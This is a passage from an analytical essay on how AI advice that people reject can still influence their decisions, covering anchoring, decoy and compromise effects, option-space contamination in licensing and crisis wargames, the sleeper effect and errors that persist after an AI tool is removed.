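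Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The answers were words rather than numbers. In four of the five experiments, participants could choose whether to consult the AI. Only the last, with 853 people, showed them the AI's answers without their asking, which makes it the closest to a recommendation that appears in every case file. Some of those participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two columns.

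| Condition | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer displayed, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer displayed, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When money was at stake, the displayed answers increased participants' average loss from less than 1 cent per question to 6.5 cents. Participants would have done better to leave every question blank.

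This effect of unrequested advice is striking, but most of it probably comes from people who accepted the AI's answer rather than dismissed it. A test for anchoring would look only at the questions on which participants didn't believe the AI, and check whether they guessed where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". Because participants choose which answers to disbelieve, a better test would randomly tell some of them that the AI had been wrong about every film so far. The size of the harm also depends on the AI. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash because it got nearly all of these questions wrong, whereas GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on all but the hardest.

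The 440-person experiment on confidence, by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School (*Decision Support Systems*, August 2026), does separate people who rejected the advice. According to Salvador's account of the procedure, each participant had a short conversation, then decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They rated their confidence, saw what they thought was an AI system's estimate, and made a final prediction. The researchers had actually set the estimate above or below the participant's own.

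The larger drop in confidence among these people isn't strictly anchoring, because their predictions may not have moved at all, but the weight of advice would have missed it. The drop also differs from findings on human advisors. In the 2015 distance experiments, judges gained confidence from nearby advice, and that gain shrank to about zero when the advice was 35–40% away but didn't become a loss. Sergeeva and colleagues also cite research in which people became more confident after advice whether or not they took it.

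Disagreement with an AI may be more unsettling than disagreement with a person, but the difference in results could also come from the tasks, because predicting a stranger's generosity is quite unlike estimating the distance between two capitals. Every participant also received advice, so some of the decline might have occurred if they had answered twice without it.

Some people in this experiment resisted the advice because they were justifiably confident in their own judgment. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites recent work suggesting that self-confidence may affect reliance more than confidence in the AI does. If so, people who judge their own accuracy well may be better protected against anchoring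 than people with a low opinion of AI.

### When moving toward the advice is sensible

Collins objects to calling any of this bias when the advice contains information, and criticizes a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues on these grounds. In the study, online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told them that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples on which it had that accuracy. In the main task, they reversed some of the model's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers often followed the wrong predictions, though less often when they had more time, and the researchers called this anchoring bias.

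Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a student will fail, and the model predicts a pass. If the model is 85% accurate, the odds of a pass become (40/60) × (85/15), or about 3.8 to 1, so the chance of a pass is 79% and the worker should switch. If it is 58% accurate, the chance is 48% and the worker should not switch. A worker who switched was reasoning correctly from what the researchers had said.

The same objection applies to the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was almost always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe about the tool, and a participant who didn't know that the researchers had picked the questions so that the AI would get them wrong might reasonably have expected its answers to be right.

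Collins also points out that whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions in a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues also made them less likely to follow right ones. A meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Collins concludes that people typically move too little toward AI advice. This is probably right for good systems, so a clinician who gives an accurate system a weight of 0.5 has not necessarily been anchored.

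The objection is much weaker for advice that people have good reason to dismiss, and weakest when it is extreme. Suppose a judge's best guess is 300, with a typical error of 100. The judge thinks it equally likely that the AI works, with the same typical error, or that it is broken and produces any number between 0 and 1,000 at random. If it says 400, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it works to 69%, and the best estimate is about 334. If it says 900, the chance that it works falls below 0.1%, and the best estimate remains 300. A judge with these beliefs has no excuse for the shift of 60 in the earlier example. (A judge with only a vague idea of the answer would have a better one.)

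Dice throws and Hütter and Fiedler's relabelled numbers can separate anchoring from sensible use, provided that participants believe the numbers are uninformative. Researchers could easily run a similar test with AI advice. They could tell officials that the system had processed another restaurant's file because of a clerical error, then show them a proposed closure of either 30 or 180 days, chosen at random. Since the proposal would have no bearing on the restaurant being judged, if officials who saw 180 ordered longer closures, the difference would be anchoring.

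### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Writing down one's own judgement before looking at the AI's may well reduce the pull of its advice, but it can't eliminate it, because the judges who moved toward useless advice had first estimates of their own. Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already hold an opinion weigh others' advice in a biased way, while those without one can come closer to weighing the available opinions equally. This agrees with Himmelstein and Budescu's calorie experiment, in which judges without a recorded first estimate gave advice more weight, but not with their forecasting experiment, so the precaution may not work the same way everywhere.

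The timing of the advice matters too. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites a study in which advice affected people's research less than the judgements they formed from it. If that is generally true, an official could perhaps use an AI system to help collect the inspection records, but hide the system's proposed closure until they had recorded their own number. Explicitly comparing the two numbers may also help. In the last of the 2015 distance experiments, people who first rated how similar the advice was to their own estimate gave it about 8 percentage points less weight.

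Giving advice less weight improves people's estimates only if the advice deserves less weight. Suppose that recording a first estimate leads people to give any system a weight of 0.3, and that the system's errors are independent of theirs. If the system is as accurate as they are, the ideal weight is 0.5, and using 0.3 makes their typical error only about 8% larger than it could be. If the system's typical error is half of theirs, the ideal weight is 0.8, and using 0.3 makes their typical error about 60% larger. Recording a first estimate therefore reduces accuracy much more when the system is excellent than when it is mediocre, unless people also learn how good the system is.

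A recorded first estimate is also useful regardless of its effect on the official. If the file shows that the estimate rose from 20 days to 40 after the official saw the proposal, a supervisor can ask about the change, even if the official sincerely believes that the proposal made no difference. Establishing what caused the change would still require a randomised comparison with officials who never saw the proposal.

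## Option-space contamination: how a rejected option changes the choice

A rejected number can pull a later number towards it, and a rejected option can also change a decision that involves no numbers. Suppose an official is choosing between a fine and a short closure for a restaurant, and an AI system proposes permanently revoking its licence. The official dismisses this as absurd and orders the closure. Without the proposal, the official would have imposed the fine, because closure would have seemed the harsher option.

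Option-space contamination occurs when an option that people rejected changes which options they consider or which one they choose. The term isn't established, but marketing researchers and psychologists have studied parts of it under names such as the decoy effect and design fixation, nearly always without an AI advisor.

### Why a rejected option should make no difference

Most theories of rational choice assume that a rejected option does not affect the choice between the remaining ones, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Devine, Goulding and colleagues illustrate it in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* with a shopper who likes two wines equally. Adding a third wine that is plainly worse than one of them should not affect which of the two the shopper buys.

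For a group of people, a related rule says that adding an option *C* can take support away from *A* but can't create any:

share choosing *A* from {*A*, *B*, *C*} ≤ share choosing *A* from {*A*, *B*}

If everyone then rules out *C*, the choice is again between *A* and *B*, and the prediction becomes stricter. The share choosing *A* should be exactly the same as if nobody had mentioned *C*.

The principle assumes that *C* carries no information about *A* and *B*, which is sometimes false. In an example by the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders salmon rather than steak, then learns that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, and switches to steak. The diner doesn't want snails, but their presence on the menu suggests that the kitchen can cook a good steak. An official might similarly take a proposal to revoke a licence as a sign that the system's data contain something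 serious. Choosing the closure over the fine would then be a reasonable response to evidence rather than contamination.

### Three ways a third beer can change the choice between two

Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?*, asked students to imagine choosing between a better beer and a cheaper one for a barbecue. In separate experiments, the researchers added one of three other beers, each illustrating a different effect.

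| Beer | Quality rating | Price of a six-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Better beer | 74 | $6.50 |
| Cheaper beer | 63 | $4.40 |
| Added beer: attraction | 71 | $6.50 |
| Added beer: compromise | 82 | $8.05 |
| Added beer: phantom decoy | 74 | $6.00 |

The attraction effect occurs when adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it most resembles. Suppose shoppers are choosing between a cheap beer and a more expensive one rated 74 for quality, and a third beer is added at the same price as the expensive one but with a rating of 71. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, but it gives shoppers an easy comparison that favors the beer rated 74. Comparing the cheap beer with the third beer is harder, because the cheap beer costs less but is lower in quality.

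The compromise effect occurs when an extreme option makes the next one look moderate. Adding the beer rated 82 puts the better beer in the middle. The better beer costs $2.10 more than the cheaper one for 11 more points of quality, and the beer rated 82 costs another $1.55 for 8 more points. Both steps cost about 19 cents a point. A student who valued every point at 30 cents should therefore buy the most expensive beer, and one who valued every point at 10 cents should buy the cheapest, so neither has a reason to choose the middle one. People may choose it anyway because it isn't the worst on either quality or price, which makes it easy to defend to others.

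A phantom decoy is an option that people can see but can't have. The last beer in the table is as good as the better beer and costs 50 cents less, so anyone who cares about quality would want it. If the shop has run out, the better beer is the nearest substitute.

The licensing case most closely resembles the compromise effect. Revocation is harsher than closure, closure is harsher than a fine, and the official chooses closure, the middle option. But the official removed revocation from the list before choosing, which people in ordinary compromise experiments don't do.

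### Options that enter and then leave

Hedgcock and colleagues studied what happens after the third option disappears. Their title refers to the 2000 American presidential election, in which many Democrats feared that the third-party candidate Ralph Nader would take votes from Al Gore. The researchers asked whether Nader could have helped Gore by entering the race and then dropping out.

In the beer experiments, one group of students chose among all three beers. The researchers then asked them to imagine returning a week later, when the shop had accidentally failed to order the third beer, and to choose again. The other group saw the same three beers but learned at once that the third was unavailable. Both groups made their final choice from the same two beers.

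| Added beer | Chose the better beer when the added beer was unavailable from the start | Chose the better beer after the added beer disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse, same price | 68% | 87% |
| Much better, more expensive | 61% | 87% |
| Equally good, slightly cheaper | 45% | 64% |

The same thing happened with unnamed presidential candidates. Support for the candidate most like the lost one was 39% after the disappearance and 19% when the lost candidate had been unavailable from the start. Across five other choices, including health plans, cars and cruises, the figures were 50% and 34%. The effect also appeared without an explicit first choice. In one experiment, Hedgcock and colleagues asked some participants only to think about their preferences before the third candidate disappeared, and 54% then chose the similar candidate, compared with 60% of those who had made an explicit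 first choice and 39% of the control group.

A rejected option probably affects the choice by drawing attention to certain criteria, which still seem more important after the option is gone. In the experiment with the slightly cheaper beer, students in the control group rated price and quality as about equally important. Those who had considered the third beer before it became unavailable rated quality as more important. In the licensing office, a proposal to revoke a licence might similarly draw attention to public safety and away from the owner's livelihood.

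In a preliminary test for this experiment, 42% of students chose the better beer when they never saw the third one. The share was similar, at 45%, when they saw the third beer marked as unavailable, but was 64% when they considered it first. If proposals from AI systems work the same way, an office could prevent much of the effect by removing unlawful or impossible proposals before the official considers them.

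However, most of these results come from people who wanted the option they lost. In the experiment with the slightly cheaper beer, 76% first chose that beer, and most of them switched to the better one when their choice became unavailable. None of the 11 students who had first chosen the cheapest beer changed their minds. An official who finds revocation absurd is more like those 11 students than like the majority who lost their first choice.

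The first row of the table is a better guide to rejected advice, because nobody chose the slightly worse beer even when it was available. The better beer still did well after the worse one disappeared. But the percentages are 26 of 30 students in one group and 21 of 31 in the other, so the result depends on about six people. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive at best.

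### Refusing a large request

Fundraisers and salespeople sometimes use a rejected option on purpose. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) introduced it in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*. They asked students to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They asked another group first to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everybody refused, but when they were then asked about the zoo trip, 50% agreed.

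A third group only heard a description of the counselling programme before the request about the zoo, and 25% agreed. Each group had 24 students, so the difference between 17% and 25% is two people. Hearing about the extreme option seems to have had little effect compared with refusing it in person.

The door-in-the-face technique has replicated better than many famous findings in social psychology. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the original experiment in *Does Social Psychology Persist over Half a Century?* and again found that people were much more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. But in a meta-analysis, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) found only a small average effect on whether people agree to a request, and no reliable effect on whether they then carry it out.

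Cialdini and colleagues attributed the effect to reciprocity. The requester seems to make a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when a different person made the smaller request.

The door-in-the-face technique depends on the requester backing down, so it is a poor model for an AI system that shows all its options at once. A chatbot that responds to a refusal by suggesting something milder is a closer match. Even then, the technique would work only if people felt they owed software a concession, and the classic experiments can't show whether they do.

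### A strike that nobody orders

Military staff could soon make choices like this using AI-generated lists of options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding a language model data on Russian troop movements and asking it to suggest ways to deter an attack.

In a hypothetical case, government advisers have to choose between economic sanctions and a naval blockade. An AI system's list of options also includes a missile strike. The advisers consider the strike and reject it as unacceptable, and 55% of them then choose the blockade.

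This result doesn't look suspicious. The advisers rightly rejected the extreme proposal, and a narrow majority preferred one of the two remaining options. Any effect of the list shows up only in a comparison with other advisers, randomly assigned to handle the same crisis without it. If 40% of them choose the blockade, the list raised support for it by 15 percentage points.

Asking the same advisers before and after they saw the list would not be enough, since some might have changed their minds anyway.

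The group without a list shows the effect of the whole list, but not the effect of the strike. The system may have described the blockade well, or mentioned a weakness in the sanctions that nobody had thought of. To isolate the strike, researchers would need a further group whose list contains everything except the strike:

| What the advisers saw (invented figures) | Chose the blockade |
|---|---|
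| No AI list | 40% |
| AI list without the strike | 50% |
| AI list with the strike, which they then ruled out | 55% |

With these figures, only 5 of the 15 points would come from the rejected option. The other 10 would be the ordinary influence of advice about the remaining options, and might be an improvement.

Experiments like this need many participants. With 100 advisers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 40% and 55% runs from about 1 to 29 points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 170 advisers per group, and the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% requires about 1,560. If advisers decide in teams, each team counts as roughly one observation, so the study would need about that many teams per group, far more than a crisis exercise usually has.

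### When decoys fail

The evidence for decoy effects is weaker than their fame suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all demonstrations of the attraction effect describe each option with numbers, as in the beer experiments. They ran 19 studies with more realistic options that let people see, taste or recognise at least one of the relevant qualities. Participants chose between drinks they had sampled, between hotel rooms shown in photographs, or between pieces of fruit that included a mouldy orange.

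None of the 19 studies found an attraction effect. The share of people choosing the option the decoy was meant to help rose slightly in 3 studies, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 14, although some of those falls happened only because a few people chose the decoy. The researchers also failed to replicate the five published studies they knew of that had found the effect with less artificial options.

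They then varied the format while keeping the choice the same. Participants could take a 73% chance of winning $197 or a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which has both a lower probability and a smaller prize than the second gamble. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the second gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, its share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second experiment with smaller prizes produced the same contrast.

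The larger effects in the laboratory may depend on a table that makes it easy to see which option beats which. An AI advisor that scores each policy, such as 7.2 for effectiveness and 5.5 for risk, presents options in the format that produces attraction effects most reliably. An advisor that describes the policies in prose may be less likely to produce these effects, though nobody seems to have compared the two formats with real AI recommendations.

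Decoys seem to have a small effect outside the laboratory. Devine and colleagues analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain, comparing pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. When one wine was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines bought in the shop that day, its share relative to its partner rose by roughly 1%. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so much data, but the researchers had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what people bought. Shops that stock different wines may also attract different customers.

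One percent of wine sales is a lot of money for a supermarket, but a shift that small would rarely change the result of a decision a government makes once. The 15 points in the invented case are probably near the top of the plausible range, because they are close to the 16–26 points that Hedgcock and colleagues found with numerical descriptions and imaginary purchases.

### Unavailable is different from unacceptable

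Even if decoy effects were completely reliable, they wouldn't necessarily apply to rejected AI advice. A phantom decoy is an attractive option that becomes unavailable for a reason unrelated to its merits, such as a shop's ordering mistake. People usually reject an AI system's extreme proposal because they think it is wrong. Hedgcock and colleagues tested only neutral reasons for an option's disappearance. They note that a candidate who drops out of a race might leave a bad impression, and that its effect on the remaining candidates is unclear.

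A bad impression could reverse the effect. An adviser appalled by the strike may become more suspicious of anything military and turn against the blockade. Distrust of the AI could add to this if the adviser wants to stay well away from whatever it seemed to favour. Support for the blockade might then fall from 40% to 30%. This would still be contamination, because a rejected option would have changed the choice among the others.

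Frederick and colleagues found some evidence of a reversal, which they call a repulsion effect. In the clearest case, 70% of participants chose Volvic Spring Water over Penta Water, but Volvic's share fell to 52% when the researchers added a bottle labelled Duck Fart Spring Water. This was the only one of the 19 results significant at the 1% level. It is consistent with the idea that a repellent option can make a similar option less appealing, but the effect of a joke option in a choice of bottled water may not carry over to a proposal to bomb somebody.

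Both reactions could also occur in the same group. If half the advisers came to see the blockade as moderate and the other half as tainted, the two shifts could cancel out, and the average would wrongly suggest that the strike option had no effect. Researchers should therefore ask the advisers how acceptable they find strikes in general, preferably some time before the experiment, and analyse those who find them acceptable separately from those who don't.

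There seems to be no direct evidence on which reaction is more common when the rejected option comes from an AI system. My best guess is that a proposal somewhat beyond what people would accept makes a similar, milder option look moderate, while a grotesque one discredits it, but research on human choice doesn't establish where the first effect gives way to the second.

### Options that never come to mind

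Advice can also influence a decision by changing which options people think of. The usual decoy experiment can't detect this because participants choose from a list the experimenter wrote, whereas in most offices people have to come up with the options themselves.

Engineers have studied a version of the problem called design fixation, in which an example limits the solutions people produce. In the study that popularized the term, *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith asked people to design products such as a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but some participants saw an example that had them. Despite the instructions, these participants included the forbidden features in their own designs more often than people who had seen no example.

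Generative AI may have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 people a visual design task. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to an initial example than people who worked without support, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to reject the AI's images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people dismiss a suggestion.

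*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received story ideas from an AI, but that those stories also resembled each other more. Similarly, AI suggestions could give each official in a licensing office a longer list of options than before while the office as a whole tried fewer kinds of penalty.

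*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports that an AI system can affect people's choices without suggesting anything. Participants could take box B alone or both boxes. Box A always held $1, and box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the largest experiment, 42–45% still took only box B, compared with 15% when a random process had filled it.

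Naito and Shirado think that people who feel predicted consider fewer futures possible for themselves. But both boxes stayed in full view, so the experiment is better evidence that people reasoned differently about their options than that they stopped considering any of them. Philosophers also disagree about whether leaving the dollar is a mistake, because a person who trusts the prediction may take their own choice as evidence about what is in box B. The effect isn't limited to AI, since predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect in a separate experiment with everyday scenarios.

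Researchers could test whether a rejected suggestion narrows people's thinking by showing some officials the AI's proposal to revoke the licence and, after they have rejected it, asking all the officials to list every penalty they would consider. If those who had seen the proposal listed more kinds of closure and fewer fines, training courses or repeat inspections than the others, the proposal would have changed the options they considered before they chose one.

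### What crisis games have tested

The best-known evidence that AI could change the options in a crisis comes from a wargame at George Mason University in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a team of people played senior American officials during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. OpenAI's GPT-4 played the same roles in a separate run of the scenario.

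The human team concentrated on the few issues it considered most urgent, while GPT-4 produced long lists that covered nearly every aspect of the crisis. These lists included plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such options, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them during the game.

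This supports the idea that AI can add to the options people consider, but the evidence is only the players' prediction about themselves. They never received GPT-4's suggestions during the game, and it is easy to approve of a humanitarian plan once the crisis is over. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the game lacked a robust control. The players were also discussing sensible options they had missed, not an extreme option they would have rejected.

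AI advice isn't always more aggressive than what humans choose. In the game, GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation, while the humans threatened force and used offensive cyber operations. An extremely cautious proposal could also contaminate a choice. If an AI system recommended doing nothing, advisers who rejected that might decide sanctions were firm enough and never consider the blockade.

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three leading models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. According to Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models provide data on those models, not on human judgement. The results therefore suggest that an AI advisor might sometimes propose a nuclear strike, but they can't show what people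 would do after rejecting it.

How often such options appear may depend on how staff phrase the question. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states played by AI. In the first two, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war. In the third, one side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't yet separate the effect of the goal from other differences between their games and Payne's. Still, a staff officer who asks a model how to win may get a different list of options from one who asks how to end the crisis, and the commander may see only the list, not the question.

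No published crisis simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given human players an extreme AI proposal, let them reject it, and compared their final choice with that of players who never saw it. The closest studies tested something else. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries faced an Arctic crisis in which the AI played Russia, as their opponent rather than their advisor. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did examine advice, comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public, but participants had to identify a military target with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, not choose from a list of policies.

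In an earlier simulated Taiwan crisis described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the organisers offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military moves and describe what each would probably lead to. The experts' first reaction was to ask for details about the assistant, which they needed to make sense of its suggestions. Such caution is sensible, but even a proposal that people question closely can change their idea of what counts as moderate.

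In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recommends the right kind of study, a simplified wargame that researchers can repeat many times with and without AI support. League and Dawson found that most wargames described as analytic, meaning they were intended to work like scientific experiments, lacked sufficient control groups. To test whether a rejected option changes the choice, the game would also need a condition in which the AI's list omits the extreme option, as in the invented case.

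Language models are inconsistent, which would make such a study easier. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or reran it unchanged. Researchers could therefore run the same request many times, collect genuine lists with and without a strike, and randomly assign each group of players one kind. The lists would differ in other ways too, so the researchers would have to match them or use a large number of each.

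### When a longer list improves the decision

Keeping AI suggestions away from decision makers would prevent contamination, but people working without AI also miss good options. The human team at George Mason, for example, overlooked evacuation plans. An official who has always chosen between fines and closures may never have thought of letting a restaurant reopen under weekly supervision. An AI system that suggests this could protect customers and spare the owner a longer closure.

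A longer list of options can improve decisions even if people choose less well from it. Suppose officials working alone have the best option on their list in 70% of cases and choose it in 60% of those, so they make the best choice in 42% of all cases. If AI suggestions put the best option on the list in 90% of cases, but distracting proposals mean officials choose it in only 50% of those, they make the best choice in 45% of all cases. The AI would make decisions worse overall only if officials chose the best option in less than about 47% of the cases where it was listed.

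Even a rejected proposal can be useful. Advisers who have to explain why a strike is unacceptable may realise that their main concern is civilian deaths, and then notice that a long blockade could also cause many. In Hedgcock and colleagues' study, students gave more weight to quality after considering a beer they couldn't have, which would help anyone who had been giving quality too little weight.

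To get the benefit of a longer list with less risk, officials could write down their own options and criteria before looking at the AI's suggestions, then add any that meet those criteria. This would preserve ideas that the AI might otherwise crowd out and make any later change in the criteria visible in the file. A colleague could also remove illegal or impossible proposals before the official sees them, as the beer experiments suggest. But that colleague should keep the full list, because an official who sees only the reasonable suggestions may come to trust a system that regularly proposes unreasonable ones.

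## Persistence: whether dismissed AI advice affects later decisions

An official who rejects an AI system's proposal to revoke a restaurant's licence may still be influenced by it when judging other restaurants, even after the office has switched the system off. This could happen in three ways. The official's beliefs may have changed, so that a second failed inspection now seems more dangerous than before. The official may have picked up a habit from the system, such as suspecting any kitchen in an old building. Or the official may remember that revocation is an option and consider it when another restaurant poisons twenty customers, while still thinking it was wrong for the first.

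An official may have good reason to use an option remembered from the system's earlier proposal. Poisoning twenty customers, for example, may justify revoking a licence. The proposal's influence is a problem if the official would have judged the second case differently without it and can't point to anything in that case that justifies the difference.

### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is an increase over time in the influence of a message from a discredited source. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* uses warnings on fake news to explain it. A reader disbelieves a claim that carries a warning, but later remembers the claim and not the warning. An official could similarly remember a claim that a restaurant's owner hides violations, but forget that it came from an AI system the office distrusts.

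The effect depends on how fast each memory fades. Suppose a message would lengthen closures by *M* days if people trusted it, and knowing its source reduces this by *D* days. If the two fade with half-lives of *m* and *d* weeks, the influence after *t* weeks is:

influence = *M* × ½^(*t*/*m*) − *D* × ½^(*t*/*d*)

With invented values of 10 days and 8 weeks for the message, and 8 days and 2 weeks for the source:

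| Weeks later | Pull of the message | Reduction because of the source | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| 4 | 7.1 days | 2 days | 5.1 days |
| 8 | 5 days | 0.5 days | 4.5 days |
| 24 | 1.3 days | 0 days | 1.3 days |

The influence rises at first only if *D*/*d* is greater than *M*/*m*. The source's effect therefore has to be large at the start and fade quickly, while the message has to be persuasive enough to still have an effect afterward.

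In a meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that people became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason to discount them had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the problem with its source after reading the message.

These conditions make the sleeper effect a poor fit for much distrusted AI advice. An official who laughs at a proposed 180-day closure was never persuaded by it, so the proposal has little influence to regain. An official who already distrusts the system also knows the source before reading the proposal. The risk is greater when somebody finds a well-argued memo convincing and then learns that a faulty AI system wrote it.

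*The continued influence effect and situation models* offers a reason the order could matter. People who know beforehand that a source is unreliable can account for this as they form their picture of events. People who find out later store that knowledge as a separate memory, which can become disconnected from the picture. The researchers expected 45 minutes to be long enough for the two to separate.

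Forgetting a source doesn't always strengthen a message, however. People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, but *The Trajectory of Truth* found that this effect shrank as the delay increased from a few minutes to a month. If the effect came from forgetting where they had seen the statements, it should have grown. The statements didn't come from discredited sources, so this doesn't refute the sleeper effect, but it suggests that the effect of familiarity alone fades with time.

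### Corrected reports and inadmissible evidence

Research on misinformation comes closer to the situation where an office formally withdraws a piece of advice. In an experiment from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire.

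Misinformation still has a small effect, on average, after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of about 0.05, roughly the difference between 52.5% and 47.5% of people drawing the wrong conclusion. Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false information several times or when the correction came after a delay.

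Judges often tell jurors to disregard evidence that the law doesn't allow. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such evidence still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. Jurors seemed to comply better, though, when the judge explained the ruling.

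In both kinds of study, people usually had no reason to doubt the information when they first received it. Jurors may even keep believing it after a court excludes it, because courts can exclude accurate recordings that the police obtained illegally. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), mock jurors largely ignored a wiretap when told it was inadmissible because it was unreliable, but were still more likely to convict when told it had been obtained illegally.

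That result is reassuring about advice people reject because they think it is wrong, but less so when an office drops an AI system over a privacy complaint or an expired contract, since staff may still believe all of the system's advice. The jurors also reached their verdicts soon after the instruction, so the study can't show whether those who ignored the wiretap would still have ignored it a month later.

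### Errors that outlast the system

The clearest evidence that an AI system can affect decisions after its removal comes from a simulated medical task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed participants images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Participants had to decide whether each sample showed a fictitious disease, based on which colour was more common. A supposed AI system labelled every sample, and participants could follow or ignore the labels. The labels were always wrong on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right on all others. After 40 or 60 samples, participants continued without the AI.

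In the third experiment of a later paper by the same researchers, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), some participants read a warning beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First part (AI on for assisted groups) | Second part (AI off) |
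|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | Assisted | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Never assisted | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | Assisted | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | Assisted, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | Assisted, warned | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Never assisted | 4% | 6% |

Participants who had used the AI thus kept making its particular mistake, perhaps because they had stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again. But they also tended to put new samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the category that the AI's bias favoured. In the second experiment of 2023, they did so 58% of the time, against 43% for people who had never had assistance. This suggests that they had learned a new rule from the AI, which would be a habit as defined here.

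A decline after an AI's removal can also come from lost practice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a field experiment with 994 students in which those who had used a basic AI tutor did 17% worse than the control group after losing access. Those students had missed a chance to learn, whereas the people classifying tissue could do the task almost perfectly before using the AI.

None of this shows that rejected advice persists, because the averages combine people who followed the AI with people who resisted it. Suppose that in the second experiment of 2023, 35% of the assisted participants always accepted its wrong labels and 65% never did. If the second group then made errors at the normal rate of 5%, the first would have needed an error rate of only 42% to produce the overall figure:

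0.35 × 42% + 0.65 × 5% = 18%

The results are therefore compatible with no carry-over among people who rejected the advice. The data are public, so someone could check how those people did in the second part. But this group would be self-selected and probably careful, so even a normal error rate would be hard to interpret.

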